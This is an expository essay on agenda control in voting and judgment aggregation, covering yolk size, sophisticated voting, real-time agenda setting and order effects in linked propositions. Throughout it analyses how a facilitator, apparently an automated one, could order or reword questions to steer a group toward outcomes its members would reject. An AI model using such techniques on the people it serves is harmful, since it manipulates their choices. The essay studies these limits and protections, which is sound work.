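*On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games* (Miller and Godfrey, 2008) collects computer simulations of the yolk. The simulations below measured it for ideal points scattered at random over a square of 10 by 10 units. The first two columns give the simulation results, and the last two follow from the limit of 2r per vote.

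| Number of voters | Average r | Furthest outward in one vote | Fewest votes from the centre to the edge of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 4 |
| 75 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 6 |
| 701 to 1,001 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 15 |
| 2,001 (a single group) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 25 |

Miller and Godfrey's simulations, with up to 2,001 voters, agree well with the earlier ones for groups of about 15 or more. The size of the yolk varies a lot between small groups but very little between large ones.

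So a facilitator has less power over a large group, but the yolk shrinks slowly. Its radius falls by roughly three-quarters as the group grows from 25 voters to about 850. Fifteen questions are still not many for a thousand people to answer, and a facilitator that wanted to move them only part of the way would need fewer.

Tovey (1990), in *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, proved that the yolk of a random sample shrinks to a point as the sample grows if the population is "strictly centered". This means that there is a middle point such that any line missing it has less than half of the population on the far side. An even spread over a square and a bell-shaped distribution both satisfy this condition. Small samples have a lopsided middle by chance, which evens out as the sample grows. The proof holds for any number of dimensions.

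Tovey could say less about how quickly this happens. He showed that for 600 voters spread evenly over a 1-by-1 square, the probability that the yolk's radius exceeds 0.2 is less than 0.000064. That radius is equivalent to 2 on the 10-by-10 square, more than ten times the average in simulations with 701 or more voters. He describes his method as too loose to be useful for 100 voters.

If the population has no middle in this sense, the yolk generally does not shrink as more people are added. Tovey's example is a population divided equally among the three corners of a triangle. If a million people were split equally among Ana's, Ben's and Carla's views, r would still be 1, and the facilitator's four proposals would all pass with two-thirds of the votes. Adding people reduces the facilitator's power if their views are spread around a common centre, but not if they form three separate camps.

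Tovey therefore warns against dismissing chaos as a concern. Many real decisions are made by small committees, and data on real voters can suggest populations without a centre. He mentions the US Congress in the 1960s, where the distribution was triangular. He recommends the radius of the yolk as a measure of how unstable a group could be.

Anyone who knows the ideal points can calculate that radius. For two dimensions, *Computing the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games without Computing Median Lines* (2019) presents methods whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of voters. When the number of dimensions is not fixed, Tovey cites a proof, to which he contributed, that even checking whether r is zero is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

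### If nobody chooses the proposals

A facilitator's power comes from choosing the proposals, as a comparison with random proposals shows. Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel (1981), in *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models*, studied a process in which each new proposal is drawn at random from the options that would beat the status quo. With Euclidean preferences and majority rule, the outcomes settle in the long run into a stable probability distribution concentrated around the middle of the group. If the voters are close to having a Condorcet winner, most of the probability is near the centre, even though the majority cycles still cover the whole space. They concluded that such chaos is "not probabilistically significant".

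The limits on a single vote help explain this. When Ana, Ben and Carla are 6.9 units from the centre, every proposal within 4.9 units of it would pass, and none more than 8.9 units away would. Most of the proposals that could pass would therefore bring them closer. A random process occasionally moves them outward, but rarely many times in a row.

Brewer, Juybari and Moberly (2024), in *A comparison of zero- and minimal-intelligence agendas in majority-rule voting models*, calculated long-run probabilities for three simple software voters who vote honestly. One version picked proposals at random from all the options, and another picked at random from only the status quo and the options that would beat it. Extreme outcomes were possible but unlikely in both. Restricting the choice to winning proposals could make the results more varied and sometimes worse.

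These results are good evidence that groups do not drift to extremes by accident. They are much weaker evidence that a facilitator could not lead a group there deliberately, because it would choose the series of outward steps that chance almost never produces.

### Whether the chaos matters in practice

Feld and Grofman name Riker, McKelvey and Schofield as sources of the early pessimism about majority rule. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, by Morris Fiorina and Kenneth Shepsle, describes some of the reactions to the chaos theorems. Some scholars treated the theorems as practical advice for a chairman who wanted to manipulate a committee. Others feared that political science would have no regularities left to explain. Riker thought politics was more dismal than economics, because people who lose in politics can lose their freedom or even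 their lives.

Fiorina and Shepsle were less worried, partly because they did not think a stable outcome was as secure as the pessimists assumed. People who dislike an outcome can invent new options, bring in a new issue, change the rules or take the decision to another body. Stable and unstable majorities therefore differ less than they seem to.

McKelvey's theorem refuted Tullock's claim that cycles stay small, but Tullock later pointed out that government policies do not change quickly or wander widely. In a 1988 paper, Feld, Grofman and Miller also credit him with the related idea that agenda manipulation can generally reach only a limited range of outcomes. In their view, the small size of the yolk supports him.

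Grofman compared the search for cycles to the search for the Loch Ness monster. He and Feld studied elections in which voters had ranked the candidates, and found a Condorcet winner in every one. Two-thirds of the elections had no majority cycles at all, and in the rest the only cycles were among candidates below the winner. Grofman also notes that a single left-right dimension accounts for about 85% of the voting patterns in the US Congress, and cycles are unlikely when one dimension dominates.

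This evidence is strong for ordinary elections, but voters in them chose from a short list of candidates that nobody had designed to produce a cycle. Grofman also acknowledges that some cycles may go unseen because groups take so few votes. A facilitator who could add options and take extra votes might find cycles that an ordinary election would never reveal.

Grofman's argument about the length of the agenda applies more directly to a facilitator. He writes that a setter may eventually be able to lead a group anywhere, but not necessarily "in our lifetime", and that anyone who notices the outcomes spiralling outward can counter this by putting a central option back on the agenda. Whether it takes that long depends on the size of the yolk, since four votes were plenty in the triangle. The remedy depends on whether anyone other than the setter is allowed to make a proposal.

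In the best-known case of successful manipulation, a few members of a university flying club arranged the votes on which planes to lease so that the club chose the fleet they wanted. Grofman doubts that many people could repeat this. The members needed almost perfect information about everyone else's preferences, and he thinks nearly any other order of votes would have failed.

However, he believes that the club had a Condorcet winner. No order of votes between two options could have kept that winner from being chosen, but the club's agenda eliminated several options at a time. The yolk limits apply only to votes between two options, so they would not constrain a facilitator that can also decide how to group the options in each question.

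## Whether foresight protects the people who answer

So far Ana, Ben and Carla have answered every question sincerely. How much looking ahead could protect them depends largely on whether the facilitator has to announce all its questions in advance.

### Working back from the last question

In the cycle of three principles, freedom beats equality, equality beats posterity, and posterity beats freedom. Suppose the facilitator announces that people will choose first between equality and posterity, then between the winner and freedom. If everyone answers sincerely, equality wins the first vote and freedom wins the second.

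Ben, who ranks equality first, posterity second and freedom last, can do better by considering the second question first. Equality would lose to freedom in that vote, but posterity would beat it. The first vote therefore decides whether the final outcome is freedom or posterity, so Ben votes for posterity over equality, his favourite. Carla votes for posterity too, and it wins both votes.

Ben has given a sophisticated answer, using a method game theorists call backward induction. Everyone answers the last question sincerely because there is nothing left to anticipate. One question earlier, each person can work out the result each option will lead to and vote for the result they prefer. They can repeat this step back to the first question.

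Ben's foresight defeated this facilitator's favourite only because the facilitator used an order meant for sincere voters. A facilitator who wants freedom to win can put posterity against freedom first and save equality for the final vote. Everyone can see that equality would then beat posterity but lose to freedom, so the first vote is in effect a choice between equality and freedom, and Ana and Carla choose freedom. Even when voters look ahead, each of the three principles wins under one of the three orders.

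### A list announced in advance

With more options, foresight can prevent some results. One option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set, which Miller defined in 1980, contains every option that no other option covers. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast used it in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981; journal version 1984) to study a setter who must fix and announce the whole list before voting starts. If the voters know which options on the list beat which, the setter can never bring about an option that the status quo covers.

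A setter can use a fixed list to replace the status quo with a target option in two ways. Either the target beats the status quo directly, or a later item on the list beats the status quo and people accept the target to avoid that item. The second way works only if the later item also loses to the target, because the list stays the same whichever option wins the first vote. If the status quo covers the target, no such item exists.

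The facilitator who agrees with Ana can still lead the group to her ideal point, (0, 2). With sincere voters, it led them from (0, 0) to a point just short of (√3, 1) and then to (0, 2). With sophisticated voters, it announces the same two proposals in the opposite order. Ben dislikes (0, 2), but if he and Carla vote it down, Ana and Carla will replace (0, 0) with the point near (√3, 1), which is even worse for him. So he votes for Ana's ideal point. The same reversal works for any target the facilitator could reach in two sincere votes.

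However long the list is, it cannot move the outcome further than two sincere votes could. One majority vote can move a group at most 2r further from the centre of its yolk, where r is the yolk's radius. If the status quo is at distance d from the centre, the outcome of a fixed list is therefore at most d + 4r from the centre. For Ana, Ben and Carla that limit is 4 units, so a fixed list of this kind cannot produce the outcome they reached with four sincere votes, which was 6.9 units out. In the simulated groups of about a thousand people, spread over a 10-by-10-unit square, 4r is only 0.7 units.

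Shepsle and Weingast thought the limit was loose and that a setter could typically get an outcome at or near her ideal point. Feld and colleagues reply that Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters, and that larger groups usually have smaller yolks. Larger numbers do not help a population split into three equal camps. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, worked out exactly which options can win under the amendment procedure when everyone looks ahead, and showed that these may be fewer than the options in the uncovered set.

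All these limits assume the amendment procedure. Many real agendas, notably in the US Congress, take other forms. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, these forms give the agenda more influence over the result, even when everyone votes strategically. The difference can be very large. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) explains how a fixed list works under the successive procedure, where voting ends as soon as a proposal passes. The setter finds a chain of majority votes that leads to her target, then lists the proposals in reverse order, with the target first.

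For example, the facilitator could take the four proposals that led Ana, Ben and Carla 6.9 units out and announce them in reverse order. If the group rejects all of them, present practice stands. Working backward from the end, everyone can see that the last proposal would beat present practice, the one before it would beat the last, and so on up to the first. Ben and Carla therefore accept the first proposal, because rejecting it would lead to one they like even less. The process ends after one vote, with an outcome that all three consider worse than present practice and that sincere voters would have rejected unanimously.

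### Choosing each question after the last answer

An agenda setter with a fixed list has to threaten every option with the same later items. If she chooses each proposal after seeing the last result, she can threaten each option with a different one. But she can then no longer commit to a later proposal, so people with foresight will expect her to do whatever suits her when the time comes.

Ali and colleagues examine which of these effects is stronger. Their article is the published version of the 2022 preprint on real-time agenda control. In their model, the setter has no vote, and whichever policy is the status quo after a fixed number of rounds takes effect. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* explicitly assumes complete information, so everyone in the model knows everyone else's preferences.

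Their opening example has four policies, w, x, y and z, and z is the status quo.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

In majority votes, y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x. In the other pairs, z beats x, y beats w, and z beats w.

If the voters answer sincerely, the setter proposes y, then x, then w. All three proposals pass and she gets her favourite.

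If the voters have foresight and she has to announce a fixed list, she can't get w. The only option that w beats is x, and z beats both w and x, so z covers w. The best she can get is x, by listing x first and y second. Voters 1 and 2 accept x because otherwise y would replace z, and they both prefer x to y.

Suppose three rounds remain, the voters have foresight, and the agenda setter chooses her proposals in real time. She can again propose y, then x, then w. All three pass, but for different reasons than before.

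| Round | Status quo | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails | In favour, with foresight | In favour, if sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | w | x | Voters 1 and 3 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| 2 | y | x | w | x | Voters 1 and 3 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| 3 | x | w | w | x | Voters 1 and 3 | Voters 1 and 3 |

In the first round, voter 1 votes to replace her favourite policy with the one she likes least. She does so because she expects the group to end up with w if y passes and with x if it fails, and she prefers w. In the second round, voter 3 votes to replace his favourite with his least favourite for the same reason.

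All three voters prefer z, the policy they started with, to w, but none of them has made a mistake. With one round left, voters 2 and 3 would replace z with y, so everyone knows that z cannot last until the end. With two rounds left, z leads to x, and with three it leads to w. Each extra round moves the result one place up the setter's ranking. She could even propose w in the first round, and voters 1 and 3 would accept it because rejecting it would lead to x.

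### One improvement per round

The general result uses two definitions. A policy is improvable if there is another policy that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer. A problem is manipulable if every policy except the setter's favourite is improvable.

Suppose there are finitely many policies, nobody is indifferent between any two of them, and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. Ali and colleagues prove that the setter then gets her favourite policy from every starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of plans in which nobody can gain at any stage by changing their own plan. They also assume that voters vote as if their own vote decided the matter.

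For a status quo q, the proof follows F(q), the policy the setter likes best among q and the policies that beat it.

In the last round everyone votes sincerely, so the setter proposes F(q) and gets it. With two rounds left, voters know that keeping q now will lead to F(q). Accepting F(q) now makes it the status quo for the last round, which leads to F(F(q)). By definition, a majority prefers F(F(q)) to F(q) unless the two are the same, so the setter can get F(F(q)). She cannot do better, because a majority will accept only a proposal that leads to something it likes at least as much as F(q), and F(F(q)) is her favourite among those.

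Each further round applies F once more, which moves the result up the setter's ranking until it reaches a policy that is not improvable. In a manipulable problem, the only such policy is her favourite. The setter does not need to plan ahead, since she can treat each round as if it were the last.

When a problem is not manipulable, the setter may get stuck. Ali and colleagues change three of the majority preferences in their example, so that x beats w and z, and w beats y. Now no policy that the setter prefers to x can beat it. If she starts from z, she ends up with x, no matter how many rounds there are. She would do better by committing in advance to propose w and then y. The voters would accept w in the first round, because otherwise y would replace z, and a majority now prefers w to y. Without that commitment, the threat of y isn't credible, because everyone knows that if z survived the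 first round, she would propose x instead. So a rule that makes a facilitator publish its questions in advance does not always protect the people who answer.

The choice of procedure matters less when the agenda setter picks questions in real time than when it follows a fixed list. Ali and colleagues show that in real time, the amendment procedure, the successive procedure and several others all lead to the same result.

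### Two issues or three

With a single issue, foresighted voters are fairly safe. Suppose the facilitator wants 30% set aside for posterity, while Ben, the median voter, wants 10%. If the present figure is between 10% and 30%, say 15%, the facilitator can't raise it, because Ben and Carla would vote against any increase. If it is 1%, the facilitator can raise it only to just under 19%, which is slightly closer to what Ben wants than 1% is.

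With two issues, whether foresight protects voters depends on what the facilitator wants. If people have Euclidean preferences, they would all welcome some change to a policy unless the policy lies within the shape formed by their ideal points. In the triangle example, the facilitator needs two of the three voters to pass a proposal. If it shares Ana's preferences, it can always improve on a policy unless the policy lies on both the line from Ana's ideal point to Ben's and the line from Ana's to Carla's. Only Ana's ideal point lies on both, so the problem is manipulable. If the facilitator starts from (0, 0) and proposes its favourite improvement each round, the group gets to within about 1.5 units of Ana's ideal point after one round, 0.5 after two, 0.2 after three and 0.1 after four.

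Now suppose the facilitator's ideal point is (0, 5), which four sincere votes could reach. The facilitator and Ana form one triangle with Ben and another with Carla. The two triangles share the whole line from (0, 2) to (0, 5), and no policy on that line is improvable. The favourite improvements stop at about (0, 2.8), and extra rounds don't change the outcome. Foresight protects the group here, although the outcome is still nearly three units from the starting point. In general, according to Ali and colleagues, a problem with two issues is never manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the shape formed by the voters' ideal points.

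A third issue removes this protection if the four ideal points no longer lie in one plane. It would be enough for Ben to want slightly more of something than Ana, Carla and the facilitator do. The points then form a pyramid with the facilitator's ideal point at the top. The three sides that meet there share only that point, so every other policy is improvable. The facilitator may therefore gain by raising an issue on which it is already satisfied with present practice.

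Ali and colleagues prove that the same holds for any odd number of voters with Euclidean preferences in three or more dimensions, as long as no four ideal points (including the setter's) lie in one plane. With more than three dimensions, this condition must hold for every set of three dimensions. Ideal points placed at random almost certainly meet it.

Their proof starts from a policy some distance from the setter's ideal point, say 10 units. A step of 0.1 at right angles to the direction of that point takes the policy only about 0.0005 units farther from it. Three dimensions offer many sideways directions, and the voters' ideal points are almost never balanced well enough for a majority to oppose all of them. So the setter finds a sideways step that a majority likes, then tilts it slightly towards her ideal point. If the tilt is small enough, the majority still gains, and so does she.

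With a fixed list, a group whose ideal points are close together is nearly safe, because d + 4r is then only slightly more than d. But a setter who chooses the questions in real time can still lead such a group to a distant point, given enough rounds.

The facilitator may need to ask a great many questions, though. She reaches the outcome after T rounds through T favourite improvements in a row, each of which beats the one before by majority vote. The limit of 2r per vote therefore applies to foresighted voters too, and the outcome is at most d + 2Tr from the centre. If the group has a small yolk, its main protection is the limit on how many questions the facilitator has time to ask.

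This does not help if the facilitator can transfer money, or anything else people value, from one person to another. Such problems are manipulable under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. In each round the facilitator can take what some voters have, keep most of it, and leave the others slightly better off. If q of n voters have to agree, n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough. That is three rounds under majority rule, and ten if 900 of 1,000 people have to agree.

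### Whether there is a last question

All of this requires a last round that everyone can foresee. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied a setter who can keep making proposals indefinitely, and found that this setter has much less power.

Ali and colleagues rework their four-policy example under Anesi and Seidmann's rules, where the process ends when the setter proposes the status quo or loses a vote. If the group is at w, the setter keeps it there. If it is at x, she proposes w, which passes. If it is at y, the voters reject x and w, because a majority prefers y to w and they know x would lead to w. So if the group starts at z, it moves to y and stays there. The setter gets her third choice instead of her first, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the result to z.

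With a deadline, voters 1 and 3 accept w because they would otherwise end up with x. Without one, the setter's freedom to reopen the question weakens her position, because she can't credibly threaten to stop at x when everyone knows she would always go on to propose w.

A setter with several rounds and a known deadline always does at least as well as one with a single round, who does at least as well as one with no deadline. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter may benefit from inventing a deadline, for example by creating a crisis or tying the decision to another that cannot wait.

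The two models fit different situations. The model without a deadline also describes a process that may stop after any round with some small probability, so that nobody knows which question will be the last. Ali and colleagues think that many real decisions do have a deadline, such as the start of the budget year. They add that the setter does not need to know the deadline from the start. If the decision is about dividing something, it is enough for everyone to learn it three rounds ahead. A facilitator would lack this power only if people remained unsure until the very end whether another question was coming.

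### Partial knowledge and partial foresight

A real facilitator may not know exactly what people want. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, analysed a setter who keeps making proposals until the voters accept one. The voters' preferences are related but differ, and each voter has private information about circumstances that affect all of them. Evdokimov examined whether the setter can still sort voters by what they will accept when everyone is very patient and the private information is very accurate.

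Evdokimov found that if the voters' information is equally accurate, the setter can do as well as if she knew everything. If one voter is much better informed than the others, whether she can depends on how much their preferences differ. Ignorance therefore does not reliably protect the voters. But the process in this model ends as soon as the voters accept a proposal, so the result does not directly show what would happen in a long series of amendments.

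Voters may also be unsure what a policy will lead to, and *Agenda Control under Policy Uncertainty* examines that case. In *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025), a committee repeatedly chooses a policy and learns from the results. The order of the votes never matters if the committee has a Condorcet winner at every stage. But under exactly that condition, an interest group that forces its favourite policy through once is never worse off later for having done so.

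Suppose the committee would have chosen policy B, but the group makes it choose policy A instead. The committee learns only about A, so B still beats every untried policy, and the next choice must be A again or B. If it is B, the committee then knows exactly what it would have known if it had tried B first and then A. Without a Condorcet winner, forcing A through might have led the committee to a third policy and reduced A's later chances. So a committee that is immune to the order of questions can still be vulnerable to someone who can force a single decision.

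Most groups will include some people who look ahead and some who do not. The setter in the four-policy example succeeds when nobody has foresight and when everybody has it. Ali and colleagues suspect that the result for partly sophisticated voters depends on what kind of foresight they have and whether it varies from person to person. Their example supports this. Suppose there are three rounds, exactly one of the three voters answers sincerely, and everyone knows who it is. If the sincere voter is voter 1, the setter can get only y, because voter 1 will not vote to replace z with anything. The setter gets w if it is voter 2 and x if it is voter 3. Voter 1's lack of foresight helps voters 2 and 3 but leaves voter 1 with her last choice.

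Ali and colleagues also leave open how much voters could protect themselves by voting as a bloc. In the example, voters 2 and 3 would both gain if they agreed to reject everything until the last round and then accept y, voter 3's first choice and voter 2's second. But the setter could propose y early, in the second round. If voter 2 then broke the agreement and joined voter 1 in accepting y, the last round would end with x, voter 2's favourite, so the agreement would protect the two voters only if voter 2 could not back out.

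## When the questions are linked propositions

McKelvey's theorem treats every option as a point in a space, but many questions of value ask whether to accept or reject a claim, such as "Future people count as much as people alive now." Accepting one claim may commit someone to others. Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to connected claims.

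### A majority for the reasons and against the conclusion

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla act as judges on three claims:

- P: future people's welfare counts equally with ours.
- Q: we can foresee our effects on it.
- R: we must consume less now.

All three agree that R holds exactly when P and Q both do. Ana accepts P and Q, and therefore R. Ben accepts P but doubts that we can foresee much, so he rejects R. Carla thinks that we can foresee the effects of our actions but that future people count for less, so she rejects R too.

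| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for consuming less and rejects the conclusion. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Philosophers often call it the discursive dilemma, a name used by Philip Pettit. A court in this position can vote on the reasons and derive the verdict, or vote on the verdict directly, and the two methods give opposite results.

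### Earlier answers that bind later ones

List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, analysed groups that consider such claims one at a time. The group's initial disposition on a claim is the answer it would give if it considered that claim alone, which here is the majority's answer. If the claims the group has already accepted imply the next claim or its denial, the group accepts what they imply, even against its disposition. Otherwise it follows its disposition. List calls this the priority-to-the-past rule, and it always produces a consistent set of answers.

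If the judges start from their shared view of how the claims are linked, the result depends on which claim comes last.

| Last claim | What majorities decide first | What logic then forces | Whose position this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | P yes, Q yes | R yes | Ana's |
| Q | P yes, R no | Q no | Ben's |
| P | Q yes, R no | P no | Carla's |

In each case two of the three judges disagree with the group's answer to the last claim, but the group already regards the matter as settled. A facilitator who wants people to consume less asks about the reasons first. One who wants the opposite asks about R early, and can also choose which of the two reasons the group rejects.

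The facilitator might even ask about the link between the claims last. The judges would then accept P, accept Q and reject R, each by two votes to one. Those answers contradict the link, so the group would have to reject it, even though all three judges believe it.

List describes a government that faces a similar problem. Each of its three members wants to spend more on a different two of education, health care and defence. All three oppose a tax increase but agree that raising all three budgets would require one. If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out an increase, approves the first two spending items it considers, and then has to reject the third. If it votes on spending first, it approves all three items by two votes to one and is committed to a tax increase that every member opposes.

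A group might let earlier answers bind it for several reasons. Courts follow precedent, governments lose credibility when they break commitments, and reversing a decision can be expensive. Some claims may also be more fundamental than others, so it makes sense to settle them first. List also mentions the opposite rule, under which a group keeps its newest answer and revises older ones. The facilitator would still have power over the three judges under this rule. If R came last, the group would keep its "no" on R and have to give up P or Q, and whoever chose between them would be choosing between Ben's position and Carla's.

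### When the order matters

Strong path dependence, one of two kinds that List distinguishes, means that one order leads the group to accept a claim and another leads it to accept the claim's denial. He proved that this is possible if and only if the claims the group is disposed to accept cannot all be true. As a group, Ana, Ben and Carla are disposed to accept P, Q and the denial of R, which cannot all be true.

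If the claims cannot all be true, some of them form a consistent set to which no other claim can be added without contradiction. The group accepts a claim outside this set if the facilitator asks about it first, but has to reject it if the facilitator asks about the set first. If the claims can all be true together, everything the group accepts follows from one consistent set, so no two orders can produce contradictory answers.

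Weak path dependence means that the order of the questions decides whether the group takes a position at all. Suppose a group of ten accepts a claim or its denial only if more than two-thirds of its members support it. Seven members accept P and seven accept Q, but only four accept both, so only four accept R. If the group is asked about P and Q first, it is committed to R, which six members reject. If it is asked about R first, it has no answer, because neither R nor its denial has seven supporters. The facilitator can get R accepted or leave it open, but cannot get it denied.

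No voting rule that treats all people alike, treats all claims alike and always gives an answer can avoid order effects in every case. List derives this from a theorem he proved with Pettit, and the case of the three judges shows why. P, Q and the denial of R each have two supporters, so such a rule must give the same verdict on all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group accepts R while rejecting P, although R implies P. Some combinations of opinion will produce order effects under any such rule, though the order need not matter for every group.

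Higher thresholds can prevent contradictions, but they also make answers easier to block. List proves that a group voting on m claims, counting a claim and its denial as one, never accepts a contradictory set if each answer needs a share of more than (m − 1)/m. For three claims that is more than two-thirds, and for ten it is more than nine-tenths, so a tenth of the group could block any answer. Weak path dependence can remain even at these thresholds. Only the unanimity rule removes both kinds of path dependence without making someone a dictator or restricting what people may believe, but a group that needs unanimity may answer very few questions.

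The order also stops mattering if people can stand in a row, perhaps from most to least willing to make sacrifices for the future, so that for every claim those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers are then those of the person in the middle. These answers are consistent because that person is consistent, so the group reaches them in any order. Ana, Ben and Carla cannot stand in such a row. Only Carla rejects P, only Ben rejects Q and only Ana accepts R, so each of them would have to stand at one of the row's two ends. If Carla also rejected Q, the row would be Ana, Ben, Carla, and every order would lead to Ben's position.

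### Answering falsely to protect a later answer

Fixing the order would stop the facilitator from choosing it, but it would not make everyone answer truthfully. Suppose the judges consider P, then Q, then R, and Ben cares most about keeping his present consumption. If he answers truthfully, the group ends up committed to R. If he falsely rejects P, he and Carla outvote Ana, and the group rejects R. Carla can get the same result by falsely rejecting Q. If both do this without telling each other, the group rejects all three claims, a position that none of the judges holds.

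Ben's false answer resembles the sophisticated votes that people with foresight cast between options, but it does a different kind of damage. A facilitator trying to learn what people value would record that the group thinks future people count for less, even though Ana and Ben both think they count equally.

List proves that under majority voting nobody can gain from a false answer if every order leads to the same result. The reverse is not true, because the order can matter even when no single person has a decisive vote and only a coalition could change the outcome. So even when everyone has agreed on an order, it is worth checking whether other orders would give a different result.

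### Choosing which claims to ask about

A facilitator who chooses the claims can have similar power to List's facilitator, who only orders them, even if people answer them all at once. Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives the example of a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. Only one of the three members believes it, so the chair instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. Each claim gets two votes out of three, from different pairs of members, and together they imply that prices will rise.

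The board might notice that the chair has changed the subject, and its answers might have left the question of inflation open. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, describes a subtler method, which replaces a set of questions with another that settles exactly the same matters. In his example, a majority of a cabinet thinks it can afford a budget deficit, and a different majority thinks spending on education should not rise. An agenda setter who wants it to rise keeps the question about the deficit but replaces the one about education with whether spending on education should rise if and only if the cabinet can afford a deficit. A majority says yes to both, which commits the cabinet to higher spending on education.

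The same trick works on the three judges. If the facilitator asks about P and Q, a majority accepts each, which implies R. Suppose the facilitator instead asks about P and the claim that exactly one of P and Q is true. Ana rejects the new claim, but Ben and Carla accept it. The majority's answers now imply that P is true and Q is false, so R is false. Either pair of questions settles all three claims, and the order within each pair makes no difference.

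Groups can prevent part of this by making their answer to each claim depend only on what members think of that claim, which Dietrich calls independence. One such rule here is to accept a claim if everybody accepts it and reject it otherwise. R gets unanimous support exactly when P and Q both do, so the answers are always consistent. Adding or removing a question never changes the answer to another. Under this rule, Ana, Ben and Carla would reject all three claims.

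But all three believe that at least one of P and Q is true, since Ana believes both, Ben believes P and Carla believes Q. A facilitator who asked only whether at least one is true would get a unanimous yes, but asking about each separately would produce answers that imply the opposite. Dietrich regards reversing a unanimous view as particularly bad, even if people express that view only by implication. He proves that, for almost all sets of more than two questions, the only rules that satisfy independence and rule out such reversals are those that always adopt one fixed person's answers. If the facilitator must also be unable to reverse any implied answer, unanimous or not, then even with two questions the only remaining rules always follow one person or always give the same answers, whatever people say.

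These theorems show that a facilitator can have opportunities for influence, but not how often it would find a useful set of questions or whether it would use one. They also assume that each person's opinions stay the same whatever the facilitator asks. If a new question changes how someone thinks about the other questions, the facilitator has another source of influence.

The exception to the theorem is a set of nested questions, such as whether to set aside at least 5%, at least 10% or at least 20% for posterity. Someone who accepts a higher figure must accept the lower ones, so each person's answers amount to a single cut-off, and majority voting gives the answers of the person with the median cut-off. This corresponds to the median voter result for options on a line, except that people vote on each claim separately.

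Dietrich also proposes requiring independence only for the premises and deriving everything else from them. This works if the premises are logically independent, as P and Q are, and here it leads to R. *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich 2006) extends the idea to any pattern of relevance among claims. Someone still has to decide what the premises are. People often reason from a principle to a verdict, but they also give up principles whose verdicts they find unacceptable. Ben's belief that he need not consume less might be firmer than any of his beliefs about the welfare of future people.

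### Path independence

Before any of these models, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a group's final choice should not depend on the path the group takes to reach it. This gives a general test for order effects. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, turned the test into formal conditions on choices from a finite set of options and compared them with other standards of rational choice.

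Suppose a group divides its options into two batches, A and B, chooses from each batch, and then chooses among the winners. Path independence requires the result to be the same as if the group had chosen from all the options at once. If C(A) stands for what the group chooses from A, the condition is

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

The condition must hold for every possible division. The cycle of freedom, equality and posterity fails it because each opening pair leads to a different winner, so at least two of the three divisions give a different result from whatever the group would choose from all three at once. A group that must always choose exactly one option can meet the condition only if its choices follow a single ranking.

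Plott's condition concerns choices among options, so it cannot describe a case in which accepting one claim logically commits a group to another. In List's model, the corresponding condition for linked claims is that every order should lead to the same set of accepted claims. The model can also represent a single person with inconsistent opinions. Gold and List (2004) use it in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain why people's answers sometimes depend on how a question is presented.

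### Logic instead of geometry

McKelvey's facilitator can lead a group almost anywhere, but when the claims are linked, consistency limits the outcomes the facilitator can reach. P, Q and R have eight possible combinations of answers, and only four fit the link between them. If the judges answer truthfully, the facilitator can reach three of those four. It cannot get them to reject all three claims, because that would require denying both P and Q, and the group has to accept one of the two to deny the other. List shows more generally that the facilitator can get the group to accept a claim only if it follows from a consistent set of claims the group is already disposed to accept.

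Even within this limit, the government in List's example could end up with a tax increase that nobody wanted. The facilitator may also be able to add premises. In a large population where 60% accept P, 60% accept Q and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both. If a conclusion rests on ten premises, each accepted independently by 90% of people, only about 35% accept all ten. If asked about the premises one at a time, this population would commit itself to a conclusion that nearly two-thirds of its members have reason to doubt. Real opinions are rarely unrelated, because people who like a conclusion tend to accept its premises, so large gaps should be less common.

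Larger groups are often harder to move in McKelvey's setting, but 36% is below half whether the population is a thousand or a million. The facilitator also needs only two answers to settle P, Q and R, rather than a long chain of questions.

McKelvey's facilitator succeeds because each new vote can replace the last result, while the facilitator in List's model of linked claims succeeds because earlier results stand. A rule against reopening settled questions would therefore stop McKelvey's facilitator after one vote, but it is what gives power to List's.

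Which model fits depends on what people are deciding and on what they do with their earlier answers.

| Kind of question | Example | Model | What the facilitator can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much, on one scale | The share set aside for posterity | Black's median voter theorem | Only positions closer to the median voter's than the present one |
| How much, on several scales | Posterity and overruling people's choices | McKelvey's theorem | Almost any position, with enough votes |
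| Which of a few separate options | Freedom, equality or posterity first | Majority cycles | Any of the three, if they form a cycle |
| Whether to accept linked claims | P, Q and R | List's model | Claims implied by a consistent set that the group is disposed to accept |

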